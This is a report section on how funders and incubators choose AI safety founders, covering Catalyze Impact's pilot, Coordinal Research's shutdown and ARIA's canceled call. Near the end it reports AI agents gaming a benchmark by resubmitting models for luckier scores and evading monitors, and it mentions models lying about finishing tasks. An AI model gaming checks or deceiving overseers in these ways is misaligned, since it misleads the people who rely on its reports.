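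Programs for first-time founders choose from this group. Ihlamur points out that the profiles don't cover the idea, the other founders or the state of the market. They also can't show how someone takes criticism or whether former colleagues would work with her again, which a program can find out.

### Predicting which scientists will do important work

Science funders have much more data, because they score many grant applications and scientists publish their results. *Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) examined more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. Grants that reviewers scored one standard deviation worse produced 7% fewer papers and 15% fewer citations, even after accounting for the scientist's earlier record. So reviewers seem to learn something from a proposal that they couldn't learn from a CV.

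Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data in *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity*. They looked only at the 102,740 grants that had scored in the top 20%, and found that scores within this group were a poor guide to which grants would be productive.

Both findings can be true because the second study covered a much narrower range of scores. That range matters more in practice. NIH now funds about 13% of applications, so its hardest choices are between, say, an application in the top 12% and one in the top 15%, where the scores are least informative. Neither study could show what the rejected applications would have produced.

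In *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (2016), Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers. If a physicist publishes 50 papers, each has a 1 in 50 chance of being the most cited. Scientists often have their biggest success fairly early, mainly because they publish more papers then.

Sinatra and colleagues also found that some scientists consistently get more citations than others from similar projects, and that this difference stays fairly stable throughout a career. A funder can therefore learn something from a long publication record, but not whether the scientist's best paper is still to come. A 28-year-old with three papers has too short a record to judge.

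These results are mostly about publishing. Li and Agha's come closest to measuring leadership, because the scientists who win these grants usually run a laboratory, and a badly run one will publish less. But a reviewer's score combines the plan with the person, so it can't show whether reviewers recognize good managers. A better study of research leaders would record whether their junior colleagues went on to do good work, whether they stopped failing projects in time, and whether other scientists used what their team built. Nobody seems to have checked whether interviews or tests can predict any of these outcomes.

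### What a program can reasonably do

A program can screen out clearly unsuitable people, probably with little effort. The Chicago investor's quick first look was informative, and a 12-question puzzle test predicted better than the Nigerian judges did. A program should be much less confident about how it ranks the remaining applicants. If 60 good candidates remain for 20 places, choosing some of them by lottery might be better than holding a third round of interviews. A lottery would also create the comparison group that most of these programs lack.

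A program can then watch people work for several weeks. None of these studies tested whether this predicts who will lead a research organization well, so the advice rests more on common sense than on evidence. But the studies do show how little a CV, a plan or a pitch can predict, and watching people work reveals things that these leave out. If staff also recorded a prediction about each person at the end of the trial, in ten years they would have better evidence than any program seems to have published so far.

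Small first grants also help if the program later chooses which recipients to keep funding. Suppose a funder has $10 million, and 1 in 20 suitable candidates would succeed if given $1 million. If it gives $1 million each to 10 candidates picked at random, it should expect half a success, with a 60% chance that all 10 fail. It could instead pay 60 candidates $50,000 each for a six-month trial, for a total of $3 million, and then give $1 million to each of the best seven. If those seven are three times as likely to succeed as candidates picked at random, it should expect about one success, and the chance that all seven fail is 32%.

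The trial is worth the money if the people chosen after it are only about 1.4 times as likely to succeed as people chosen at random. If the funder learns nothing from the trial, it has wasted $3 million and should expect only about a third of a success. The trial's value therefore depends on whether six months of work produces something the funder can judge, which is much harder to arrange when there are no customers.

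## Founder programs already tried in AI safety

Several programs already help people start AI safety organizations, and most borrow from the models in earlier sections. Catalyze Impact, a nonprofit incubator, set out to run a program like Charity Entrepreneurship's. Catalyze's founder, Alexandra Bos, had been in roughly the top 3% of more than 1,000 applicants to Charity Entrepreneurship. Entrepreneurs First runs def/acc, a program for defensive technology, and the venture firm Fifty Years runs 5050, which helps researchers set up companies.

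| Program | Who can join | What it offers | Nonprofit or company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyze Impact | Individuals and teams, with or without an idea | Co-founder matching, mentors, introductions to donors, a stipend on request | Either |
| Constellation Founders Residency | Founders who have settled on an idea | Six months of desks, advice and introductions, but no money | Either, mostly nonprofits |
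| Seldon | Very young companies | A 12-week accelerator and investment | Companies |
| Halcyon Futures | People starting new projects | Help with launching, grants and investments | Either |
| 5050 | AI researchers | Help with building a start-up | Companies |
| def/acc | People working on defensive technology | Help from Entrepreneurs First with building a start-up | Companies |

The programs often back the same organizations. TamperSec, a hardware security company, received support from both def/acc and Catalyze, and Coordinal Research went through Catalyze and then 5050. Adding up the programs' results would therefore count some organizations twice, as with Activate and the Department of Energy.

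Seldon is a research laboratory and an accelerator. Esben Kran and Finn Metz founded it in early 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, and it runs its program in San Francisco, according to *Founder Toolkit*. Talos Network is piloting an incubator for European organizations that work on AI policy.

Constellation, a research center in Berkeley that houses more than 25 AI safety organizations, used to advertise an incubator that was open to people without an idea. It does not accept such people into its current residency and suggests a fellowship instead. Constellation argues that people exploring ideas already have plenty of support, and that founders struggle more at the next stage, when they have a plan but lack staff and contacts. The residency will take three to six teams in January 2027. Constellation expects most of them to have funding already, so even if nearly all of them survive, that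 will be weak evidence that the residency's desks and introductions helped.

Other people still think the earlier stage needs help. In late 2026, keesbrinkmans and two or more co-founders set up a two-week program in San Francisco for people who want to found an AI safety organization. They had 30 participants about a week after learning that they had funding (keesbrinkmans, 2026, *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch*). They received only five applications in the first two days, three of them spam, but by the end they were turning people away, so there is some demand for such programs. A few days is not long to vet 30 possible founders, though a mistake also does much less harm when the program lasts only two weeks.

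### Catalyze's plan and its pilot

Catalyze has published more about its aims and results than the other programs. It originally planned to bring together up to 20 people for three months, the first online and the other two in London. About half would be researchers, some with a proposal for an organization, and the rest would have managed projects or built companies. Participants would test possible partners by doing assignments together, then pitch to a group of donors.

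The plan would have cost $635,000, or about $32,000 per participant. Catalyze thought it could run a reduced version for $260,000. By about June 2024 it had raised roughly $130,000 and was preparing what it called an adjusted program. Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, was an early donor and gave enough to cover about three months of running costs. He worried that most of the team had little experience building organizations and that there might not be enough senior researchers to lead many new ones. He also disclosed that he was an unpaid adviser to Catalyze and that MATS benefits when its alumni found organizations.

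Before the pilot, Catalyze Impact wrote down what would count as success. Among other things, it wanted:

- at least 30% of the new organizations to raise more than $1 million each within a year
- at least four papers at leading machine-learning conferences within two years
- at least three in five participants to find a co-founder they still worked with four months after the program

Catalyze deserves credit for publishing these targets in advance, which hardly any other program in this report has done. But in its later update on the same page, it reported results on different measures. At the end of the pilot, which ran from November 2024 to February 2025, 85% of participants said the London phase had been at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. They also estimated that the program had helped them found their organizations about 11 months sooner on average.

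If the pilot took about three months, participants were estimating that they would have needed 14 months to get as far without it. That estimate can't be checked, though it could be right for someone who met a co-founder and a donor there, and participants made it just after finishing a program whose mentors and donors they still needed. In a hiring notice later in 2025, Catalyze described the figure slightly differently, saying that the program "either enabled the founding" of an organization or saved 11 months on average. It is unclear how that average treats founders who would never have started without the program, since they could not report a number of months saved.

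According to the same notice, the pilot had over 200 applicants. The 11 organizations that came out of it named 16 founders in total, so if all 16 applied individually, about one applicant in 12 became a founder.

### The 11 organizations

Catalyze Impact introduced the organizations after the pilot. Eight were nonprofits or expected to be, and three were companies. The organizations included Wiser Human, which tests whether AI systems can get around the safeguards meant to control them; More Light, which protects whistleblowers at AI companies; Anchor Research, which studies how AI systems behave when they run for days or weeks; and Netholabs, which records the brain activity of mice to build computer models of brains.

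Seven of the 11 listed only one founder, which is surprising for a program built around finding a co-founder. Some founders may have preferred to work alone, and Greenberg and Mollick's data don't suggest that solo founders do worse.

The organizations were looking for far more money than the donor circle was likely to provide. Ten of them named an amount, totaling $4.5 million to $6 million. According to Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Seed Funding Network*, the circle considers three to six proposals in each round, and a nonprofit might get $50,000 to $300,000. Of the three organizations Catalyze highlighted in its update, Luthien had raised nearly $190,000 through the circle, Coordinal $110,000, and Wiser Human $15,000, about 4% of what it had asked for. The update came only months after the pilot, too early to judge the $1 million target, but all three were still far from it.

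The list also went out of date quickly. Two of the 11 organizations, both aiming to automate AI safety research, merged to form Coordinal, which has since shut down. Cecilia Callas had co-founded the AI Leadership Collective to run fellowships for employees of AI companies, but in her testimonial for the update she described a communications project. Changes like these are normal for new organizations and may well be improvements. Catalyze wrote in its hiring notice that its organizations "now work on challenges from AI control tooling to hardware security", but did not say how many were still running or what they had produced. A donor would learn much more from a short table of all 11, with their status, staff and published work, than from the 11-month estimate.

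### What readers warned about at the start

Catalyze Impact first announced its plans in *AI Safety Research Organization Incubation Program*. A reader whom Catalyze addressed as Joe supported the idea but wrote a long list of cautions. He agreed that a world with many more good safety organizations would be better, but said this doesn't show that a program for creating them makes the world better, because people who rush to start a mediocre organization might have built a great one if they had taken longer.

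Joe also thought the most valuable organizations would be among the hardest to create. If an incubator makes founding easier for everyone, people will still pick the easiest projects first, which are often the ones others are already doing. He particularly worried about expecting a new organization to have a detailed plan within a few months. Suppose a funder gives two founders six months of funding to look for a new approach. They know they will be unemployed in month seven if they have nothing to show, so they will probably choose something safe. Joe suggested that six months of real exploration needs about two years of guaranteed funding, for the people if not for the organization.

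Another reader claimed that all the leading AI companies had begun as attempts to found safety organizations, and asked how Catalyze would avoid starting another such company. Someone else disagreed, saying that Anthropic, for example, had intended from the start to build the most capable models. Catalyze answered that it would select participants for their values and help them choose legal structures that are hard to change later. One reader proposed that Catalyze keep an option to buy each organization for $1 billion. The founders and investors would then gain nothing from raising its value above that, so they would have less reason to join a race for the most powerful systems.

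The first worry fits Coordinal's history rather well. The second hasn't come true for Catalyze so far, as none of the 11 set out to train a frontier model.

### Coordinal Research, from first match to shutdown

Ronak Mehta finished a research program at MATS in fall 2024, left his job as a machine-learning engineer and joined Catalyze's pilot. He wanted to build a system that automates AI safety research. A researcher would type a request, such as repeating another team's experiment with one change, and the system would write the code, run the experiment and return a report. He reasoned that companies would automate AI research anyway, so safety researchers ought to have the same tools early.

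Mehta writes in a May 2026 postmortem on Coordinal Research that Catalyze matched him with someone, and that they parted in late January 2025. He then teamed up with Jacques Thibodeau, another participant who had been working on almost the same idea. They spent much of the next few months writing proposals to ARIA, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Foresight Institute. None of the proposals led to a grant.

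In April, Mehta met a funder through a shared office who had turned him down at his Catalyze pitch. Mehta spent about three hours writing him a single email, and the funder and some smaller supporters agreed to put in $125,000. The founders hadn't yet decided whether Coordinal should be a nonprofit, though Catalyze still called it one when reporting that it had $110,000 in seed funding. But Mehta was tired of waiting for grant decisions and thought a company could raise money faster, so he spent a day registering one in Delaware. The backers invested the $125,000 through a SAFE, on the same kind of terms as Entrepreneurs First's second investment.

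The two founders held equal shares. That September they joined 5050 and worked on a new product for supervising AI agents, but they split in October. In November Mehta started again with a third partner, Leo, and they parted in late January 2026. By then he had worked with three possible co-founders in a little over a year. He believes both later splits were right and that he should have acted sooner, but chose not to describe the reasons.

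The partnership with Thibodeau would probably have counted toward Catalyze's target, because the two were still working together four months after the pilot ended. They separated four months later. A program would need to track its matches for at least a year to know whether they last.

Mehta then made a last attempt on his own. He ran his system on RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. A score of zero matches the starting solution, and a score of one matches a good reference solution. Over a month, and with about $30,000 of computing, his average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624. This is his own figure and leaves out some outliers, but it suggests that the system worked. The website meant to let other people use the system was less successful, and a friend he showed it to couldn't work out what to do.

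He was exhausted by then and decided to continue only if he got funding. Coefficient Giving had shown interest in an organization that would automatically repeat published research, so he sent it a one-year budget of $1 million, eight times what Coordinal had raised. Coefficient Giving declined in April, citing a lack of research experience. Coordinal still exists as a legal entity, and the SAFE would apply again if Mehta restarted it.

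### Mehta's explanations for why it failed

Mehta gives several reasons, and they point to different remedies.

He thinks large AI companies build most safety tools anyway, and faster than a small outside group can. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, made his first system unnecessary and later included most of what another of his tools did. This is the most convincing of his explanations because anyone can check it. Coordinal Research failed to foresee the problem. In its original pitch for donations, it discussed weak AI models, the cost of computing, skeptical researchers and the danger of speeding up the wrong research, but not the possibility that someone else would build the same thing.

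Mehta also thinks his funding was too small. More than half of the $125,000 had to go on computing and contractors. The rest would have paid two people in the San Francisco area about $5,000 a month each for six months. He suggests that a grant like this may do more harm than good, because it keeps founders going without letting them do what they set out to do. But when he left Catalyze, he was asking for $100,000 to cover six months, so he had badly underestimated what he needed, a mistake that an incubator with experienced mentors should be able to catch.

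More money wouldn't necessarily have saved Coordinal. If Mehta and Thibodeau had received $1 million in early 2025 and spent it on the platform, they would have built a much better one, but Claude Code would still have overtaken it. Mehta seems to agree, since he wishes he had ignored the platform and run the RE-Bench experiments six to ten months earlier. The experiments would have cost about a quarter of what Coordinal raised.

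A third explanation is that investors mostly want security products, such as software that sits between a company and an AI model and blocks dangerous requests. Mehta reports that everyone in 5050's AI safety group learned this. Founders who wanted strong funding had to give up much of their original safety aim. This is normal for a market, since a bank will pay to stop an AI agent from leaking its customers' data, but nobody has an obvious reason to pay for a better understanding of why the agent would leak it.

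Nonprofits have the opposite problem, according to Mehta, because there is effectively one large funder and founders have to convince it. However, neither Coefficient Giving nor the three other funders that Coordinal approached in early 2025 gave it a grant, so it isn't clear that less concentrated funding would have saved it. Coefficient Giving's stated reason was about the applicant rather than the topic, and other funders could easily have reached the same view.

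Mehta also blames himself for a good deal. He was working as a manager, a researcher and a cloud engineer at once, and he rarely showed anyone what he had built because it never seemed ready. He refused to give funders a numerical estimate of how much his work would reduce the risk from AI, and now thinks he probably should have given one. A commenter disagreed, arguing that refusing was reasonable because invented numbers are too arbitrary to guide a decision.

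This is only Mehta's account. He showed it to Thibodeau and Leo before publishing it, which makes serious errors less likely, but they or the funders might rank the causes differently. The account also adds context to Catalyze's testimonials. In 2025 Mehta wrote that he couldn't imagine Coordinal existing without Catalyze. A year later he still spoke well of the program, but he wondered whether "no org at all would have been better", with independent funding and much less administration. Catalyze may therefore have caused an organization to exist that Mehta isn't sure should have existed.

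### Luthien and TamperSec

Two of the other organizations from the pilot made a stronger start. Luthien, a nonprofit in Seattle, is turning research on *AI control* into software for companies. AI control means supervising an AI system on the assumption that it may be working against you, for instance by having a more trusted system check its code before anyone runs it. Luthien's founder, Jai Dhyani, is an experienced machine-learning engineer who has worked at Meta and Amazon. He said he had enough money for more than a year within three months of the program.

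Luthien raised nearly $190,000 for its one founder, Dhyani, while Coordinal raised $125,000 for two, so Dhyani had about three times as much per person. Donors may have thought Luthien had the better plan. The difference in funding may also explain some of what happened later, since Coordinal's Mehta spent much of 2025 looking for money.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave Luthien a seed grant. The grant would be useful outside evidence if the fund decided independently, but it may be part of the money that Catalyze counts as coming through its own donor circle. The fund was also relying on a prediction of what Dhyani would do. We would know much more about whether Luthien's software works if AI companies adopted it, or if researchers tried to defeat it and published the results.

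TamperSec had broader support. By the end of the pilot, it had backing from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Entrepreneurs First and a group called Impact Academy, as well as Catalyze. Its founder, Jonathan Happel, is developing a box that fits around existing AI servers, detects tiny physical changes and deletes a secret key if someone tampers with the hardware. He had built two versions by the end of the pilot. Governments that had agreed to limit AI development might want the box because it would make it harder for any of them to disable the monitoring equipment on their own chips.

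Four organizations choosing the same founder is better evidence than one, even if some of them relied on each other's judgment. But Happel had been working on TamperSec full-time since September 2024, two months before the pilot began, so Catalyze probably deserves only a small part of the credit if TamperSec succeeds. Unlike most of the 11, TamperSec can also be judged by whether customers buy its product. Happel hoped to have a version ready for the market in 2025, and a paying data center would be stronger evidence than more grants.

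### ARIA's canceled call for a founding team

The largest attempt to create a new AI safety organization came from a government, through ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI program. Its program director, David Dalrymple (davidad), originally proposed having a very capable AI work inside a secure facility to produce narrower AI systems, each with a mathematical proof that it was safe for a particular use. An AI that balances a power grid, for example, might come with a proof that it will never overload a line, provided the mathematical model of the grid is accurate.

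ARIA wanted a new nonprofit to do the machine-learning research for its Safeguarded AI program. In an early phase, it paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months developing proposals, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. In June 2025 it invited anyone to apply for a single grant of £18 million for work from 2026 to the end of 2027.

ARIA's call *Safeguarded AI* (2025) shows how much a funder can ask of founders before they have an organization. ARIA didn't expect companies and universities to meet its governance and security standards, so they couldn't run the work directly, but they could set up a separate nonprofit. New founding teams were also welcome. Applicants could write up to 50 pages, with at most ten on the technical questions and up to 40 on the board, security, hiring and long-term finances. They also had to secure pledges of at least £3.6 million from other funders,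 conditional on ARIA choosing them. Anyone without a full-time chief executive had to explain how they would recruit one.

These requirements were sensible for an organization that might handle dangerous technology, and outside funders would also have given ARIA a second opinion. But the requirements favored people who already knew wealthy donors and senior engineers. Mehta's experience suggests that an unknown founder would struggle to raise £3.6 million on a promise.

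ARIA never made the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier AI models had improved faster than he had expected when he designed the program. He now thought many of the abilities the new organization was supposed to develop would soon "come online" anyway. Close to the application deadline, he told ARIA's chief technology officer that they would more likely than not select nobody. The chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and the chief executive agreed.

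ARIA decided that the job was no longer worth £18 million, so we can't learn from the call whether a founding team could have done it. ARIA's reason resembles Mehta's first explanation for Coordinal's failure. In both cases, people planned an organization around something that AI systems couldn't yet do, and the AI companies seemed likely to achieve it first. This risk is especially high for an organization that takes a year to set up.

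Stopping was probably a good decision. The director had spent two years planning for this organization and could easily have funded the best available applicant, but ARIA's managers made it easy for him to change his mind. The decision did hurt applicants, some of whom had spent months on long proposals, lined up donors and perhaps asked engineers to promise to join them. ARIA could reduce that harm in future calls by agreeing in advance to pay finalists for their time if it cancels.

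The program continues, but ARIA revised its plans in May 2026, and Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple, who is now an adviser. The program is building free tools that help AI agents write software along with a proof that the software is correct. It has also committed £22 million to eight projects that will test such proofs on real security problems, including how to contain AI agents and protect the code on Android phones, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA now calls these eight projects "TA2", a name that once referred to the new nonprofit, so TA2's funding could be mistaken for money given to the founding team.

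## Can founder programs work for alignment research without a market test?

No market test stops an alignment organization that keeps persuading donors of a mistaken idea. The doubt about founder programs for alignment research therefore goes like this:

1. Funders can't reliably pick good founders in advance.
2. A program therefore backs many people and lets later results decide which organizations grow.
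3. That works only if the results arrive soon, reflect the real goal and are hard to fake.
4. Alignment research produces few results like that.
5. So a program may create many organizations without much progress on alignment.

Earlier sections gave plenty of evidence that founders are hard to pick. Whether the conclusion follows depends mostly on how good the feedback is, which varies a lot between kinds of alignment work.

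### What a weak test costs

Suppose a program gives 100 teams $200,000 each, and 10 of them are good, meaning they would make real progress on alignment with more money. After a year, the program tests all 100 teams and gives $2 million to each one that passes. The table compares an accurate test, which passes 80% of the good teams and 10% of the others, with a weak test, which passes 50% of the good teams and 30% of the others.

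| | Accurate test | Weak test |
|---|---|---|
| Good teams that pass | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Other teams that pass | 9 of 90 | 27 of 90 |
| Total funded | 17 | 32 |
| Share of funded teams that are good | 47% | 16% |

Including the first grants, the program spends $54 million with the accurate test, or about $7 million for each good team it ends up funding. With the weak test it spends $84 million, or about $17 million per good team. That is only slightly better than giving $2 million to all 100 teams without testing them, which would cost $20 million per good team.

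Recruiting more founders makes this worse if the best candidates joined first. Suppose only five of the next 100 teams are good. A program using the accurate test would add about 14 organizations, four of them good, while one using the weak test would add 31, with only two or three good ones. The weak test would seem better to anyone who judged the programs by how many organizations they added.

Teams also learn what funders reward. If the other 90 teams in the first group got better at passing the accurate test, so that 30% of them passed instead of 10%, the program would fund 35 teams, and 27 of them wouldn't be good.

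### Ryan Kidd's case for founders, and Oliver Habryka's reply

Ryan Kidd of MATS thinks AI safety needs many more founders. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), he argues that the field gives researchers more status, more pay and better access to advisers than it gives people who build organizations. He also thinks grantmakers have held back young organizations that wanted to grow. He expects a good founder to add more than another researcher would, because a founder can recruit and train many other people. Kidd acknowledges a conflict of interest and says he hasn't supported his claims as well as he would like.

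He would like the field to grow 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. By his figures, the number of working researchers was growing by 25% a year, which would make it about six times larger in that time. Tenfold growth would require about 33% a year, and hundredfold growth about 78%. This gap helps explain why he wants more organizations that can train and employ people.

Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, replied to Kidd that he also wants more people to start organizations, but that "we don't have the forces of the market on our side". Founders in an ordinary market can start with a poor idea and learn from customers, but Habryka thinks alignment founders need to understand the problem well enough to notice their own mistakes. He wants founders to show this by writing publicly about alignment, or to spend a long time with a mentor who does.

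This follows from the lack of feedback, but it doesn't solve the problem of choosing people. Habryka himself says writing a lot isn't a great predictor of who will run a good organization, and that he doesn't know what is. A program that selected founders for strategic judgment would have to recognize it in advance, probably by asking people who already share the program's views.

The two also disagree about whether growth makes selection harder. Kidd thinks later programs and funders can keep high standards even if many weaker candidates arrive. Habryka replies that people who believe they deserve money will work against the selection process, so everyone's signals become less reliable. In *Tell people as early as possible it's not going to work out*, he recommends telling people promptly when they aren't a good fit. Kidd says MATS hasn't felt much pressure from the people it rejects.

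Habryka and Kidd couldn't even agree on whether participants in MATS, Kidd's own program, had improved. Habryka thought it was obvious that the typical participant had become worse over several rounds. Kidd was confident that participants had become better. He pointed out that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and that mentors' ratings and coding test scores had risen. Habryka answered that he would also expect more competition if more people were trying to game the process. Someone who had attended both an early and a recent round guessed that quality had fallen slightly, but remembered more very incompetent people in the early round.

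Kidd and Habryka disagreed partly because Kidd was mostly describing skill at running machine-learning experiments, while Habryka cared more about whether participants understood the risks from AI. Both are reasonable things to want. But if two well-informed people can't agree on whether a program's participants got better or worse in three years, a funder will find it hard to tell which of 30 new organizations is making progress.

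### How much experience a founder needs

A MATS mentor whom other readers call Neel generally recommends founding an organization only after some time in the field. He says founders constantly have to answer hard questions with nobody to defer to, and often don't find out when they are wrong. He struggles to think of a successful AI safety organization without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Kidd pointed out that Neel had published relatively few papers and had little mentoring experience when MATS first approached him, and has since become one of the field's best mentors. But MATS loses much less on a mentor who turns out badly than it would on a founder who does so with a $2 million organization.

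Kidd agrees that strong researchers should found research organizations. He mainly wants to encourage people without research skills to start other things, such as training programs, and to pair good managers with good researchers. So the practical disagreement about research founders is smaller than it appears. A matching program could follow this advice by requiring an experienced alignment researcher on each team, but it would then compete with existing organizations for the senior people they need.

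Another reader objected that incubators, pitches and requests for feedback all push founders toward what the field already believes, and that asking the field for feedback won't reveal a problem everybody has overlooked. The reader worried that programs would produce a fifth company that tests AI models instead of something new. Kidd replied that only three or four decent-sized organizations do such tests, and that new ones could specialize in different dangers. This is persuasive for testing, where there is clearly more work than the existing teams can do. But it doesn't address the worry about neglected ideas, and a program that judges founders by other people's enthusiasm would probably turn away some of the most original founders.

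### When a failed bet does more than waste money

Backing many ventures makes sense for an investor partly because she can't lose more than she puts in. Cleo, one of Kidd's readers, objected that AI safety is different because an organization can also make the risks worse.

Suppose a program funds 100 organizations at $1 million each, and 10 of them do $20 million worth of good each. The net benefit is $100 million. If two of the others speed up dangerous AI and do $50 million worth of harm each, that benefit disappears. A program would also need to keep out organizations like those two, and a test of technical ability wouldn't necessarily do that.

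Kidd thinks serious harm is unlikely, because so many people already work on making AI more capable that one small organization makes little difference. He makes exceptions for a new company training leading models and for an advocacy group that turns people against AI safety. This seems right for most small research teams. But a program also changes people's careers in ways it can't control. One reader helped with recruiting at AI safety workshops between 2018 and 2020, and their clearest effect on a participant was that the person later left another job to work on AI capabilities at OpenAI. Kidd estimates, though, that only about 2% of MATS alumni work on capabilities at the leading companies.

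### Work that customers can judge

Some safety work has customers. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* compares this work to cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that made people confident enough to do business online. A hospital, for example, might buy software that checks what its AI agents are about to do. If nobody buys the software, its founder will find out within months.

Revenue has other advantages. A founder who can't tell whether she is making progress on alignment as a whole can pick a smaller problem and learn from her customers. A company can also approach many investors instead of the few large donors in AI safety. And failure is easier to see in a company than in a research group, which may publish papers that nobody uses.

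But customers pay to solve the problems they have now, and participants in 5050 learned that investors mostly want security products. A safety method can work on current models and sell well, but stop working on later models. People who want more alignment start-ups acknowledge these dangers and hope to attract investors who will wait longer for results. A company that hopes a large AI developer will buy it for its expertise also has a reason to keep its findings secret.

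Habryka expects many young founders to end up selling *reinforcement learning environments*, simulated tasks that AI companies use to train models. He imagines a founder selling an environment that trains models to find facts in Wikipedia and calling it safety work because it reduces mistakes, when it mainly makes the models more capable. Kidd knew of only two such start-ups that had come out of the AI safety field, compared with about 150 organizations that promote safety.

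Another reader thought that some of these environments would make AI safer. Current models often lie about things like whether they have finished a task, so a monitor that reported every lie would raise far too many alarms. If training made lying rare, each report would be more useful. An environment that teaches honesty may well make AI safer in this way. But an AI company might pay the same price for one that doesn't, so you couldn't tell from a founder's sales which kind she was making.

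### Substitutes for customers

Nonprofits need some other test. Each of the following can help, but a team can pass any of them without making AI safer.

| Test | When the answer arrives | How a team could pass without helping |
|---|---|---|
| Go/no-go point | On a date agreed in advance | It reaches a target that turns out not to matter |
| Replication by another team | Weeks or months after a result | It answers the wrong question correctly |
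| Adoption by AI developers | Months or years | Its method makes products better but not safer |
| Prize | Whenever somebody wins | It meets the written rules but not their purpose |
| Expert panel | Weeks | Its judges share its mistake |
| Benchmarks for safety failures | Hours or days | Its model behaves well only in tests |

A go/no-go point is useful when a project depends on one uncertain fact. Suppose two founders think they can detect lies by looking at a model's internal activity. They could agree to stop if, after nine months, their detector can't catch 80% of the lies told by a model they haven't seen before. The funder should have somebody else train that model and keep it hidden from the founders. Even if the detector passes, it may fail on a more capable model that represents lies differently.

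Replication can show whether the 80% was luck, but not whether the founders chose the right problem. *leogao's shortform*, a collection of notes on doing research, says that most well-executed research is useless because it went in the wrong direction. If that is right, a funder who checks only for careful work will keep funding a lot of useless projects. Independent checks still matter, because careless work on the right problem doesn't help either.

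Developers' adoption of research is stronger evidence of its value when they have to give something up to use it. A company that delays a model by a month because of an outside team's test probably takes the test seriously, but we learn much less when it adds a free tool that also pleases customers. Developers also have reasons to avoid a test that would embarrass them, so low adoption doesn't always mean the work is bad.

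A prize could reward an idea from someone no program would have chosen. Kidd suggests more bounties and contests for this reason. But somebody has to define success beforehand, and most people can't work for three years without pay in the hope of winning. Prizes therefore work better for solving a well-defined problem than for starting an organization that is still working out what problem to solve.

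Expert panels can judge whether a research direction makes sense, but the experts may all make the same mistake. Suppose each of five judges is right about a project 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will be right about 84% of the time. If they all learned the same assumptions from the same people, the majority may be right no more often than a single judge.

This is a real danger in AI safety. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field where young researchers can train, find funding and publish their own work without leaving the community. MATS tries to include people with divergent views on the committee that selects its mentors, and requires people to declare conflicts of interest. But one of Kidd's critics argued that MATS had dropped mentors who worked on the real problems in favor of mentors who worked on easier ones. Kidd said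 this referred to two mentors, and that dropping them had been a hard decision. A funder could bring in a few judges from neighboring fields, such as security or statistics, who have less reason to protect the field's favorite ideas.

Using several tests raises the share of good teams among those that pass, but it also rejects more good teams. If a program required teams to pass two independent tests, each as weak as the one in the table of invented numbers, about 11 of the 100 teams would pass both. Roughly a quarter of those would be good, up from 16% with one test, but the program would have rejected seven or eight of its ten good teams. Spending the money on improving one test would probably work better.

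### Safety failures that a computer can score

Much of what alignment researchers worry about hasn't happened yet. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, an academic chapter on the field's funders, points out that this limits feedback on what works. But some failures already occur often enough to measure, including *sycophancy*, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief instead of correcting it.

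*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could fix ten alignment failures, including deception, made-up claims and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents shared their results and kept trying new methods for up to 48 hours.

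The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. A method that raised a model's rate of honest answers from 60% to 80% closed half of the gap to 100%, so it scored 0.5. The researchers combined the scores from three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root. A method that scored 0.5 on two benchmarks and zero on a third would get zero overall, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving only some of them. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

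For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Most of the gains held up in longer adversarial conversations and on larger models. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the results didn't generalize, so they needed several different tests.

The researchers also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods, and gave them up to eight hours each. On all seven failures they worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after about six hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved the scores and passed the check on the model's other abilities. The comparison was uneven because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison, and the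 28 people may not represent the best alignment researchers.

The researchers also started 30 runs with a human idea and 30 without, and the agents did about equally well in both. For problems like these, a founder may add very little by supplying the initial research direction. The agents are also cheap. Running five of them for 48 hours costs around $960, or about $4 an hour each, not counting the chips they use for training.

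So a team of two that wants to spend a year trying fixes for sycophancy is a poor candidate for a new organization. An AI company or an existing lab could try hundreds of fixes in a week, and might overtake the team as Claude Code overtook Coordinal. Kidd wrote in 2025 that AI would increasingly replace or supplement people whose main skill is running experiments.

The automated researchers still needed people to choose the failures, build the benchmarks, keep some of them hidden and watch for cheating. The monitors found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, most often an agent resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. The human researchers warn that an agent that tried harder to avoid detection could do more damage. So automation may increase the need for people who can lead work on new tests and reduce the need for people who propose fixes. Automation could later take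 over some of the work on tests too, and the human researchers suggest building systems that turn a few examples of a new failure into a full test.

Nobody can yet run this kind of contest on the hardest alignment questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment includes many vaguely defined tasks whose answers people struggle to check. Automated research could then produce a convincing argument that a new system is safe, with an error that neither humans nor AI agents notice, even if no agent were trying to deceive anyone. A human organization without good feedback could make the same kind of mistake, though more slowly.

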